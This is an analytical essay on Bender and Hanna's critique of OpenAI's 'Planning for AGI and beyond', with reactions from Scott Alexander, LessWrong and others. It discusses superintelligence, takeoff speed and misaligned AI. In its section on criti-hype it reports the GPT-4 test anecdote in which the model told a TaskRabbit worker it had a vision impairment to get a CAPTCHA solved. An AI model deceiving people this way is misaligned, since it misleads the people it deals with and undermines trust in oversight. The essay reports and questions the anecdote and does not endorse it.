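# Bender and Hanna's Critique of OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and Beyond"

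## What OpenAI's post said

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published the essay "Planning for AGI and beyond" on the company's website on 24 February 2023. It set out how OpenAI meant to bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) into the world. The linguist Emily M. Bender attacked the essay in a Twitter thread, which Futurism covered in *Experts Slam OpenAI's Meaningless New Promises About AGI*. She objected that OpenAI was not building AGI, had no standing to decide what benefits humanity, and was already doing harm. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna have made the same case against similar texts on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000.

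OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Most people first heard of it after 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a system trained on text to predict and produce text). Within three months, VentureBeat estimated, hundreds of millions of people had come across the company, and Microsoft had reportedly invested $10 billion in it. Microsoft also used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot into its search engine, Bing. In mid-February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent two hours with the new Bing and received messages declaring love for him and urging him to leave his wife. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab" (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*).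 Nine days later, Altman made learning from public release a central part of his plan for AGI.

Altman (2023), in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, thanked ten people by name for reviewing drafts, including Scott and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Soares (2023), in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, compared parts of the draft with the final wording, showing some of the changes Altman made late on.

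### Benefits, risks and the refusal to stop

Altman defines AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), which OpenAI published eight days before Altman's post, repeats the Charter's wording. Altman's definition is based on intelligence in general, for which he proposes no test, rather than on paid work done with little supervision.

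He first says that AGI could bring more abundance, a much faster world economy, new scientific knowledge, and help for everyone with almost any mental task. He then warns of misuse, drastic accidents and disruption to society. Because the upside is so great, he writes, it is neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing AGI forever, so society and the developers must "figure out how to get it right".

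Altman gives the size of the upside as the reason a permanent halt would be neither possible nor desirable. It is easy to see why a huge benefit would make a halt undesirable. He doesn't explain why it would make one impossible, but presumably somebody would always want the benefit enough to continue. He rules out only a permanent stop, and later in the post he supports slowing down at certain moments.

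Altman grants that nobody can predict exactly what will happen and that progress "could hit a wall", but he says he can state three principles. AGI should help humanity to flourish as fully as possible. People should share widely and fairly in its benefits, in access to it and in its governance. Developers should get through the "massive risks" by releasing weaker versions first and learning from them, which would reduce the number of situations where humanity has only one chance to get things right. In the draft, he had hoped to "avoid" such a situation; the published post uses "minimize" instead.

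### The first footnote: "gifts" and the preferred timeline

Altman attached a footnote to the sentence about getting it right. In it he lists some "gifts", developments that had turned out better than OpenAI once expected:

- AGI will apparently take huge amounts of compute (processing power), so the world will know who is working on it.
- An older picture of how AGI might arise now looked less likely. In that picture, programs that learn by trial and error would compete with one another and evolve intelligence in ways people could not really observe.
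- Language models had advanced further than almost anyone predicted, and these can learn from what humanity collectively prefers and has written.

The footnote then discusses strategy, and the preference for an early AGI appears only here. Altman distinguishes the timeline, meaning how soon the first AGI arrives, from the takeoff, meaning how quickly that AGI leads to far stronger systems. The timeline could be short or long and the takeoff slow or fast, which makes four possible cases. He writes that "many of us" think the safest is a short timeline with a slow takeoff.

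A slow takeoff leaves more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt. A later AGI would seem to leave more time still, but Altman gives two reasons for preferring a short timeline. The first is that coordination seems easier if AGI comes soon. He does not explain why, but the usual thought is that fewer organisations are competing early on, so fewer have to agree. The second is "compute overhang", the stock of hardware that exists but that AI developers have not yet put to use. If chips kept improving for twenty years while AI methods stood still, whoever then found the right method could run it at once on an enormous amount of unused hardware, and capabilities would leap. If the method is found early, there is less spare hardware, and further progress has to wait for new chips. On this argument, an early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely, so researchers would have less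 time before AGI but more time after it, when they would have powerful systems to study.

### Gradual deployment

The largest part of the post concerns the short term, for which Altman first proposes gradual deployment. OpenAI would release successively stronger models and gain experience of running them in the real world. He expects powerful AI to make the world change much faster, and he thinks people will cope better if the change comes in steps. A gradual transition would give the public, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, experience its good and bad effects, adjust the economy and pass regulation. People could also work out together what they want "while the stakes are relatively low".

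Altman also argues for a tight loop of release, learning and correction because nobody can foresee the path AI will take. He writes that society will have to decide what AI systems may do, how to combat bias and how to handle lost jobs, and that the best answers depend on that path. Most expert predictions in the field have been wrong so far, he says, which makes "planning in a vacuum" very difficult.

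Altman's second footnote, attached to that remark about planning, gives two examples from OpenAI's history. When the company started, its founders did not expect scaling (making models larger and training them with more compute) to matter as much as it did. Once they saw that it was critical, they also saw that a nonprofit could not raise enough money for the mission, "and so we came up with a new structure". OpenAI also originally thought it should release everything. Altman now calls that wrong and says the company should instead find ways to safely share access to its systems and their benefits. He adds that OpenAI still open-sources some things and expects to open-source more, and that he still sees huge benefits in society understanding what is going on.

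Altman generally wants people to use AI more. OpenAI promotes this by open-sourcing some models and offering others through its API, which lets outside developers build on them. He believes wide access will lead to better research, less concentrated power and a broader range of contributors.

But Altman also writes that OpenAI is becoming more careful about creating and releasing its systems as they get closer to AGI, and that it will need more care than many users would like. He says some people in the field think the risks of AGI are fictitious. He would be delighted if they were right, but OpenAI will "operate as if these risks are existential", that is, as if they threatened human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. At some point, he writes, the harms of deployment, such as helping malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy or speeding up an unsafe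 race, could grow relative to its benefits, and OpenAI would then significantly change its plans. He does not say what would show that this had happened. Soares had found the sentence about changing plans vague in draft and asked for more detail; the final version has three extra words, "around continuous deployment".

### Safety, capability and the "global conversation"

Altman's second short-term aim is to make models more "aligned and steerable". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. As an example of progress, he cites the move from the first version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained further to follow instructions.

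Altman wants the intentions of both society and the user to count. Society would agree on "extremely wide bounds" for the use of AI, and individuals would have a lot of discretion within them. OpenAI's products would start out fairly constrained, but users could easily change how they behave. He hopes that the world's institutions will eventually settle the bounds; until then, OpenAI plans "experiments for external input". OpenAI had already announced in its post of 16 February that it was working on a customisable ChatGPT, and had accepted that this would mean allowing outputs that other people, and OpenAI itself, might strongly disagree with. It had also conceded that setting all the limits alone would break its Charter's promise to avoid undue concentration of power.

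OpenAI says stronger models will need new alignment techniques and tests that show when the current ones are failing. In the shorter term, it plans to use AI to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models and monitor complex systems. Later, it hopes to use AI to come up with ideas for better techniques.

Altman therefore claims that safety and capability often have to advance together. He calls it a "false dichotomy" to discuss them separately, and reports that OpenAI's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. If so, a laboratory that wants to do good safety research has a reason to keep building stronger systems, or at least to have access to them. OpenAI makes a related point in its Charter, that it must be at the cutting edge of capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Altman adds the condition that the ratio of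 safety progress to capability progress must increase, but does not say how anyone would measure it. This condition is missing from the draft passage that Soares reproduces, where he had commented that capability work traditionally runs far ahead of alignment work.

The third aim takes up a single sentence, in which Altman hopes for a "global conversation" about how to govern these systems, distribute their benefits fairly and share access fairly. He doesn't propose a forum or a date.

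### OpenAI's structure and the commitments

Altman next discusses the company's incentives, relying on arrangements OpenAI had made years before. When OpenAI (2019) announced its "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times their investment, and the company expected lower multiples in later rounds. Anything above the cap would go to the original nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

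Altman writes that the cap is meant to weaken the temptation to seek unlimited profit by releasing something catastrophically dangerous, and to share the proceeds with society. He says the nonprofit can override any for-profit interests. It could cancel what the company owes its shareholders if safety required it, or pay for the world's largest experiment in universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone).

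Altman also cites the Charter's clause on rivals, which is more definite than his summary of it. In the clause, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Altman writes that OpenAI would assist others "to advance safety" instead of racing with them late in AGI's development, and he omits the trigger.

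He states these arrangements as facts. When he discusses outside oversight, he mostly writes about what "we think" is important, and he puts some of it off to an unspecified time.

| Commitment | Its terms in the post | How Altman puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Assisting a rival | The Charter has a clause on assisting other organisations instead of racing them late in AGI development | Fact ("We have") |
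| Profit cap | A limit on what shareholders can earn | Fact ("We have") |
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit governs OpenAI and can override for-profit interests | Fact ("We have") |
| Independent audits | "Efforts like ours" should submit to them before releasing new systems | Opinion, with a plan to say more "later this year" |
| Independent review before training | Outside review before work starts on training future systems | "At some point, it may be important" |
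| Limits on compute growth | The most advanced efforts would agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models | "At some point", in the same sentence |
| Public standards | Rules for when to stop a training run, judge a model safe to release or withdraw it from use | Opinion |
| Government insight | Major governments should have insight into training runs "above a certain scale", which he does not specify | Opinion |

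On 16 February, OpenAI had already said that it was exploring partnerships for third-party audits of its safety and policy efforts, but it had not tied those audits to the release of new systems.

The post describes OpenAI's structure as of February 2023. A copy of the post in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* entry includes a note dated 28 October 2025, in which OpenAI says this information is outdated and refers readers to its *Our structure* page.

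### Superintelligence and takeoff

The last part of the post is about the long term. Altman argues that because humanity should determine its own future, developers should share information about their progress with the public. He adds that all attempts to build AGI should face "great scrutiny" and that major decisions should involve public consultation.

He describes the first AGI as one point on a "continuum of intelligence" and thinks progress will probably continue beyond it, possibly keeping up the past decade's pace for a long time. Such progress would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He warns that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, and so could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology.

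Altman discusses AI that can speed up science separately, because it might also speed up its own development. Each improved system could then help produce the next one sooner, and major changes could follow surprisingly quickly. He expects the final stages to go fast even if the transition begins slowly. He also thinks a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, so he says the organisations building AGI will probably need to coordinate and slow down at "critical junctures". Even if technical alignment did not require slowing down, it could be necessary to give society enough time to adapt.

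Altman says the transition to a world with superintelligence is perhaps the most important project in human history, and both hopeful and scary. He writes that success is "far from guaranteed" and that both the possible gains and the possible losses are "boundless". He ends by imagining humanity flourishing to a degree that probably nobody can yet picture, and hopes that OpenAI will contribute an AGI "aligned with such flourishing".

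## What Bender and Hanna objected to

Emily M. Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, was disputing claims about language models well before ChatGPT. In 2020 she and a co-author published a thought experiment, retold in TIME's profile of her, in which an octopus stands for a large language model. Two people on separate desert islands talk through an underwater cable. The octopus listens in, learns to predict their replies well, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. This works until a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer because it has never come across a bear or a stick and knows only which words tend to follow which.

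Hanna used to work on Google's Ethical AI team and is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She told KQED that AI hype works through fear of missing out, with managers afraid that competitors will overtake them and teachers afraid that they are failing to prepare their students. By then she and Bender had published a book, *The AI Con*.

Bender and Hanna stream their show, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, live and then release it as a podcast. In the three earliest episodes on DAIR's list, they read a single essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. They have kept the same method since: they put a text on the screen, read passages aloud, argue with them, look up the citations and ask who stands to make money. In *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), the episode of 7 April 2023, Hanna said she tells her students that people's commitments show in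 their citations and footnotes. The tone is rude, and sometimes the hosts themselves think they have gone too far. Bender opened the next episode, *It's All Hell* (2023), by apologising for having mocked a Microsoft researcher's profile picture.

None of the episodes DAIR describes is devoted to "Planning for AGI and beyond". On 3 March 2023, a week after Altman published it, the hosts recorded *Don't Be A Lawyer, ChatGPT* (2023), about ChatGPT and the law. In April they critiqued three newer texts. In May they quickly covered a month of AI news, mentioning Altman only for a tweet about AI replacing doctors and teachers. On Twitter, Bender argued against the post directly. Hanna's relevant arguments come from episodes about similar texts.

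### Bender's thread

Bender went through the post bit by bit in late February 2023. She began by calling it "just gross" because, in her view, OpenAI's people believe that the company is "really in the business of developing/shaping 'AGI'" and that it has the standing to judge what would be good for everyone.

Futurism also reports that Bender accused Altman of a "rhetorical sleight of hand" for introducing AGI as a hypothetical and then immediately treating it as something that has "potential". She is right about the wording. Altman first describes what AGI could do "if" somebody successfully creates it, then drops the "if" and writes that it "has the potential to give everyone incredible new capabilities". A sympathetic reader could assume the "if" still applies, and Altman returns to "would" when he discusses the risks. But this kind of slip makes it easy to forget that AGI does not exist.

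Bender complained that Altman treats OpenAI's models as a step towards AGI and expects readers to nod along. "Your system isn't AGI, it isn't a step towards AGI", she wrote. For example, Altman says that OpenAI is becoming more careful as its systems get closer to AGI, which takes for granted that they are getting closer.

Altman had also argued that a gradual transition would give institutions time to put regulation in place. Bender thought people instead needed protection from companies and governments that use "AI" to cut costs or dodge accountability, and that regulating some future AGI would not provide it. She listed harms already happening to privacy, to the people whose creative work AI companies had taken, and to the "information ecosystems" everyone relies on, as well as harms from systems that reproduce biases on a large scale. She wrote that an organisation that cared about benefiting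 humanity would not develop or spread technology that does these things.

To these objections the podcast adds another, that OpenAI's warnings advertise its product.

### Whether OpenAI is building AGI

Bender denies that ChatGPT is a step towards AGI, but if nobody can say what AGI is, nobody can show whether she is right. Her position is easier to defend as a demand for proof. A company that says it is getting closer to AGI should define it and say how it measures progress, and Altman does neither. VentureBeat made a similar complaint at the time, that the field had no agreed definition of AGI and no metrics for telling whether anyone had achieved it.

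Bender draws a separate argument from the octopus thought experiment. If a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning, then making it larger will not change that, and ever larger language models will not lead to general intelligence. This is partly a claim about what such systems will be unable to do, so the abilities of later models are directly relevant to it.

The hosts discussed the problem of definition further in April 2023, when they read "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 154-page paper in which Microsoft researchers described early experiments with OpenAI's new model, GPT-4. Bender admitted that she had not read all of it. Her main objection was that the tests lacked construct validity, meaning that nobody had shown that they measured what the researchers thought they did. The bar exam, for example, was designed for human candidates, and nobody has shown what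 a language model's score on it means.

She then looked up the source of the paper's definition of intelligence, a 1994 editorial in which 52 psychologists defended intelligence research after the publication of *The Bell Curve*. Hanna described the book as a racist text that had a large influence on American welfare policy. The psychologists stated that some racial groups have lower average IQ scores than others. Bender called this "flat out racism".

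The definition's bad source matters more for the idea behind it, that intelligence is one quantity on which people and then machines can be ranked, than for the experiments, which it does not prove wrong. Bender credited her criticism of this idea to a paper by Baria and Cross on the comparison between brains and computers. Altman seems to need the same idea when he defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" and places the first one on a "continuum of intelligence". If intelligence is a bundle of different abilities, a system could be far better than people at some things and very bad at others, and there might be no moment at which it overtook them in general. Altman could answer that a system better than people at nearly everything would count as AGI on any view, but he does not give that definition, though it would be a reasonable one.

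Bender and Hanna have since returned to the subject of AGI. In October 2023, on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they read "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", an essay by Agüera y Arcas, the Google executive whose writing had filled their first three episodes. Eight months earlier, Altman had put AGI in the future, and without an agreed test neither man could prove the other wrong. In December 2025, after a new paper on definitions of AGI was published, the hosts took up what Hanna called one of their "favorite and or least favorite topics" (Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, 2025).

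Anyone can drop the term "AGI" and still ask whether the next model will help criminals or put many people out of work, two worries Altman raises in his post. Bender similarly told a US House committee that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term and suggested talking about automation instead. People would then ask what somebody is automating and why, how well it works, who benefits and who gets hurt, and these questions apply however capable the system is.

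### Who decides what benefits humanity

Bender's objection to OpenAI's authority is about who should make the decisions, so it would apply even if the company were weeks away from AGI. Altman partly agrees with her, since he wants the public to have a say, and OpenAI had already conceded that it should not set all the limits on its systems alone. But he has already made the largest decision, that developers should go on to build AGI, and he invites the public to discuss only how. He also proposes no forum or date for that discussion, so OpenAI keeps control of when to ask and whom.

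In the April episode, Bender said she wanted regulation that makes OpenAI accountable for whatever its models put out. She and Hanna were reading GPT-4's system card, in which OpenAI described the model's risks and what it had done about them. By their account, OpenAI held users responsible for the content. Hanna found this absurd and compared it to making people liable for the results a search engine gives them.

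They also found examples in the card of the present harms that Bender had listed in February. OpenAI did not describe the model's training data. It gave privacy two paragraphs, although, as Hanna pointed out, the research it cited there had shown that people can extract personal information from language models. In one of OpenAI's before-and-after examples, a user asks how to express hatred of Jews in a way that Twitter would not take down. The released model still supplies a sentence declaring dislike of people who follow Judaism.

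These are real failures, and OpenAI published them itself. But a list of harms is not enough to support Bender's conclusion that an organisation that cared about humanity would not build such technology at all, since cars and medicines hurt people too. Judging the technology requires comparing its harms with its benefits, and considering who gets which and whether the people harmed have any remedy. Bender does not attempt that comparison in the tweets Futurism quotes. Altman doesn't attempt it either, and most of the benefits he describes lie in the future.

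Bender and Hanna again asked who would benefit in January 2025, when they discussed Altman's essay "Reflections" on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. By then Altman was sure that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and he was promising superintelligent tools that would bring abundance and prosperity. The hosts observed that he did not say for whom. In the 2023 post, he had at least called for sharing the benefits widely and fairly.

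### Warnings as advertising

Altman writes that OpenAI will operate as if the risks of AGI are existential. On the podcast, Bender and Hanna treat such warnings as sales talk. They call it "criti-hype", the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and spreads them by warning of its power. A company that warns its product might escape human control is also telling investors and customers that the product is extremely powerful.

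Bender criticized the part of the GPT-4 system card about power-seeking. OpenAI had given the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. Bender described this as checking whether it could "go rogue and be evil" and called it "the most ridiculous bit of criti-hype".

She criticized a widely reported anecdote from these tests. In it, GPT-4 sends a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, a request to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asks whether it is a robot, it replies that it has a vision impairment. A language model only produces text in response to other text, so Bender wanted to know what the researchers had typed, and at what point the model's text went to a worker instead of to somebody watching the test. OpenAI's description left this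 unclear, and Hanna briefly wondered whether the exchange had happened at all. These objections count against the press coverage and OpenAI's write-up, but not against running the test, since a company that might be wrong about a danger should look for it before releasing the product.

Bender's remarks on acceleration come closest to Altman's post. In the card, OpenAI lists the risk that releasing GPT-4 will push other companies to move faster, and in the post Altman worries about "accelerating an unsafe race". Bender summed up OpenAI's position as launching into an arms race and telling everyone else to follow it for how to race carefully. OpenAI could reply that others would race anyway and that a careful leader is better than a careless one, but every competitor can say the same and use it as a reason to carry on.

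The hosts read the "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter in the same spirit. The letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. It cited the "stochastic parrots" paper, which Bender had co-written, to support a sentence about AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Bender protested that the paper was about large language models and had nothing to do with human-competitive intelligence. The letter also cited the "Sparks" paper and a technical report by OpenAI to support the claim that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks.

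Hanna said the criticisms getting attention suited the business model of the people making them, and she begged journalists to look at who was signing such letters and who was getting rich. The letter calling for a six-month halt is a doubtful example, because a halt is an unlikely way to sell AI, although it would have left OpenAI in a very strong market position.

OpenAI's history better supports her argument. According to the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024), the company had no business model before it released ChatGPT and DALL-E, its image generator. Its leaders believed that AGI would solve the problem and that profits would follow. When an audience laughed at Altman's account of this, he told them he actually believed it. In December 2024 Bender and Hanna invited the journalist Brian Merchant onto Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 to review OpenAI's early publicity.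 DAIR's summary of the episode describes the assurance that "AGI will figure it out" as "purely for the investors".

"Purely" goes too far if Altman meant what he told that audience. In her opening tweet, Bender says that OpenAI's people *think* they are in the business of AGI, which accuses them of delusion more than fraud. People can believe a warning they profit from giving, and the warning can still be true.

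Bender and Hanna overlooked this in May 2023, when they discussed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was then warning in interviews that AI threatened human existence. Hanna answered that Hinton was a multimillionaire who had sold a company to Google for $44 million and invested in companies that make language models. But an investor in those companies also has a reason to keep quiet about their dangers, so Hinton's wealth is a weak reason to dismiss his warnings.

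Bender and Hanna widened the argument in *The AI Con*. According to Voices of VR's summary, they argue that AI "boosters" and AI "doomers" both assume that AI is all-powerful and inevitable. This fits Altman fairly well, since he promises abundance and warns of catastrophe in the same essay, and says that society cannot stop AGI forever. It fits less well with people who fear AI and campaign to stop it, since they can hardly think it inevitable. In November 2026, Bender and Hanna were still attacking "AI safety" grifters in an episode of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* about the American elections.

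### Could anything count against the post?

One could also object that Altman's post is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. Bender does not use the word in the tweets that Futurism and VentureBeat quote, but the objection naturally extends her complaint about claims that readers must take on trust. It is fair to some sentences in the post but not to others.

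| What Altman writes | Kind of statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress will probably continue after the first AGI, possibly at the past decade's pace | Undated forecast | Stagnation after AGI, once people agreed that AGI existed |
| The final stages will go fast even if the transition begins slowly | Undated forecast | A slow finish, if anyone could tell which stages were final |
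| If the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifts, OpenAI "would significantly change our plans" | Promise without a trigger | Unclear, since he names no level of harm |
| OpenAI would assist others instead of racing them late in AGI development | Promise without a trigger in the post | Unclear, since he does not say when "late" begins |
| A cap limits what shareholders can earn | Checkable statement about structure | Legal documents that contain no cap |
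| The nonprofit can override for-profit interests | Checkable statement about structure | Legal documents that give it no such power |

Altman's forecasts are hard to prove wrong. If AGI arrives, he can say he was right to plan for it, and if it doesn't, he can say it hasn't arrived yet. Without a definition, people could even disagree about whether it had arrived. But he openly admits the uncertainty, and making up a date would have made his forecast easier to test without making it more honest.

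Altman's promises are a bigger problem, because he offers them as reasons to trust OpenAI. If a company never names the conditions of a promise, outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept it. Altman's sentence about changing plans does not commit OpenAI to stopping deployment if things go badly, though one reader took it that way in a comment under *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Soares's notes on the draft. A significant change could be a complete halt or a few more months of testing, and OpenAI would judge whether the balance had shifted. The company could be more definite when it wanted to, as in the Charter's clause on assisting a rival.

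The blogger Scott Alexander mocked this side of the post in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He imagined an oil company that plans to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite future date and keeps pumping oil until then. He asked whether such a company would wait forever for final proof of a crisis. Alexander distrusts OpenAI's motives, as Bender does, but he believes the danger from AI is real. The oil company's delay is alarming because climate change is real, so his comparison works only if the danger from AI is real too.

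The charge fails for the statements about structure, because lawyers can read the documents and see whether the cap exists and what powers the nonprofit holds. Only an actual dispute would show whether the nonprofit's board could use those powers against investors and staff who opposed it.

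## How other readers took the post

Reactions to Altman's post mostly depended on what readers already thought of AGI. People who doubted the idea saw the post as marketing or delusion, while people who feared AGI saw it as an inadequate safety plan. But many in both groups complained that Altman promises restraint later without saying when.

Some readers liked the post. VentureBeat found tweets calling it "fascinating" and a "must-read for anyone who expects to live 20 more years". Another person thanked Altman for the reassurance, saying "it was all getting rather scary", even though the post discussed "massive risks". A few tweets are not enough to show how most readers felt.

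The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training* was a straight news report. Its headline came from one sentence in the post, about giving governments insight into large training runs. The report also mentioned, as Altman does not, that some researchers think scaling is a dead end because a model needs a basic understanding of the world that it cannot get from training data alone.

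The VentureBeat columnist thought Altman came across as "a kind of wannabe biblical prophet" and rewrote his post as a chapter of Isaiah. More seriously, the columnist noted that OpenAI had used this kind of language since it was an open, nonprofit laboratory. But by 2023 it had billions of dollars from Microsoft and a huge number of users who thought of ChatGPT as a toy or a work assistant and knew little about the company's plans for humanity.

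### Readers who doubted the concept

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, called AGI "a sci-fi marketing ploy" in tweets that Futurism quoted. He expected AI to improve steadily, with no magic moment at which it becomes AGI. Altman could agree that there is no such moment, since he describes the first AGI as one point on a continuum. But the lack of one is a problem for the promises he made that depend on how close AGI is.

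Daniel Bashir (2023), in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*, argued that transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot, have fundamental limitations that prevent anything people might call AGI, though he was impressed by what they could do. He suggested dropping the term "AGI" and "just saying what we mean", since loaded words let people make "vague statements that sound important, but say little".

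Unlike Giansiracusa, Bashir also tried to define the term. He would count a system as intelligent once it could recognise situations that call for action and act in them. Beyond that threshold, it would be more intelligent the more efficiently it learned new skills. Altman could have used a definition like this to say how far along OpenAI was. Bashir also noticed that when Altman writes of releasing "less powerful versions of the technology", the technology is presumably AGI. That would make ChatGPT a weak version of AGI already, which is the assumption Bender complained about in her thread.

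Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, tweeted that he was with Bender "in smelling delusions of grandeur at OpenAI". Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, wrote that Silicon Valley was run by "a cult believing in a machine god", an idea she said she would once have called a conspiracy theory.

Marcus doubted OpenAI's opinion of itself, but he still worried about AI. In an essay written the same month, *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, he and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, asked governments to allow research but pause large-scale deployment until there was a framework for ensuring safety. They compared chatbots to new drugs, which companies first test on a few people and then on more, once regulators have seen evidence that they are safe. Altman's gradual deployment also goes in steps, but a drug company needs a regulator's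 permission to take the next step, whereas OpenAI would decide for itself.

### Scott Alexander's argument

Alexander, who thinks AI could destroy humanity, replied to Altman at length in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* on 1 March 2023. He compared OpenAI to an imagined ExxonMobil that has consulted the leading environmentalists and makes firm commitments for when climate change "starts to be a real threat". An environmentalist would wonder whether there is a single, noticeable point at which that happens, and whether it has already passed. Alexander felt the same about Altman, who neither apologises for what OpenAI has done nor plans to stop doing it.

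Alexander then raises an objection to his own comparison. Each extra fraction of a degree of warming does harm, but AI may be harmless until it reaches a certain level. GPT-3 didn't hurt anyone, so it might be fine to build chatbots now and worry later. He answers that the chatbots "burn timeline", because every advance brings dangerous AI closer and leaves alignment researchers less time to learn how to control it. Over the previous year, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from around 2043 to 2031, leaving researchers eight years instead of twenty.

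Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. There is also a problem with using these figures against OpenAI, since a forecast can move either because a company has sped up progress or because people have learned from its results that the task was easier than they thought. Only in the first case has the company left people with less time.

Altman defends OpenAI's releases by arguing that people learn more from real systems and adapt better to gradual change. Alexander replies that this is a reason to go slowly, releasing one model, waiting until society has fully adapted and researchers have learned everything they can from it, and only then releasing the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February, and it was preparing GPT-4. Alexander's standard is too strict, since society may never fully adapt to anything,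 but even a much looser one would have ruled out this schedule.

Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasons, so he guessed at three longer arguments that might lie behind the post.

- **The race argument.** Safety research is worth more when researchers have stronger models to study. They can already work on stopping a language model from saying bad words, but they can't yet work on stopping an AGI from inventing superweapons. Suppose the responsible developers are two years ahead of the irresponsible ones. They can afford to slow down by two years in total, and they should save those years for the period just before AI becomes dangerous. Until then they should go at full speed.
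- **The compute argument.** Altman gives a short version of this in his footnote on compute overhang. Alexander imagines an AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably handle, and one with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not. Researchers need as long as possible between the two. If they discover the most efficient methods now, further progress will require giant computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. If they don't, the first AI might discover those methods itself and quickly turn into the second.
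- **The fire alarm argument.** At some point an AI may do something frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone, and governments and laboratories may finally act. It would be better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before, and faster progress now might lengthen the gap.

In each of these arguments, OpenAI gives up time now to gain time later. Alexander doubted that this would work. OpenAI had not kept its lead. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had models comparable to its GPT models within months, and little-known startups soon matched its image generator. The alignment researchers he had talked to already had all the work they could handle with existing models. One told him that acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on. The plan also depends on companies becoming careful just when their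 lead is most valuable, and on governments responding sensibly to a crisis.

Readers on the forum LessWrong discussed the same exchange under *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*. One quoted a calculation by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Altman had thanked for reviewing his draft. Christiano calculated that if going faster loses a year now and gains half a year later, and later years are twice as useful for safety, the two cancel out. He thought that progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3. Another reader wouldn't have been surprised if the preference for an early AGI was "a post-hoc rationalization" of what Altman wanted to do anyway. This reader called Altman's statements about existential risk "cheap words" in a sense, but thought it much better that he had made them.

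A third LessWrong reader could not see how an early AGI would mean less compute overhang. If AGI came very soon, developers could still buy much more computing power, which would leave room for a sudden jump. Altman was presumably thinking of a long delay, but the reader had found a gap in his argument, because hardware that a company could readily buy but hasn't yet is also a kind of overhang.

Alexander also considered a more cynical explanation, that OpenAI is an ordinary company that publishes nice statements to defuse criticism. He cited Brian Chau, who argued that a company can make itself sound exciting by calling itself dangerous, because this looks like self-criticism instead of boasting. That is almost exactly what Bender and Hanna mean by criti-hype. Alexander was unsure about the cynical explanation because OpenAI had talked about the dangers of AI since its founding but, in his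 view, had also started the race that alignment researchers most wanted to avoid.

Alexander was also thinking of FTX, a cryptocurrency company that had recently collapsed amid fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had published many fine statements about doing good, and people at the company had been very kind to Alexander. He now wished he had been warier of a likeable man whose company claimed to be saving the world. He thought such people might be lying, or might be less clever than they think, so that their plans fail before doing any good.

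Alexander asked who would decide, under the Charter's clause about assisting a rival, whether a project has a better-than-even chance of building AGI, what AGI means, and which projects are "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious." He wanted OpenAI to specify what would trigger the clause and what it would then do, so that it could not change the criteria later. ExxonMobil's equivalent would be a legally binding promise to change its ways at exactly 1.5 degrees of warming. The doubters also ask what AGI means, and the question matters here because nobody can enforce a clause whose main term is undefined.

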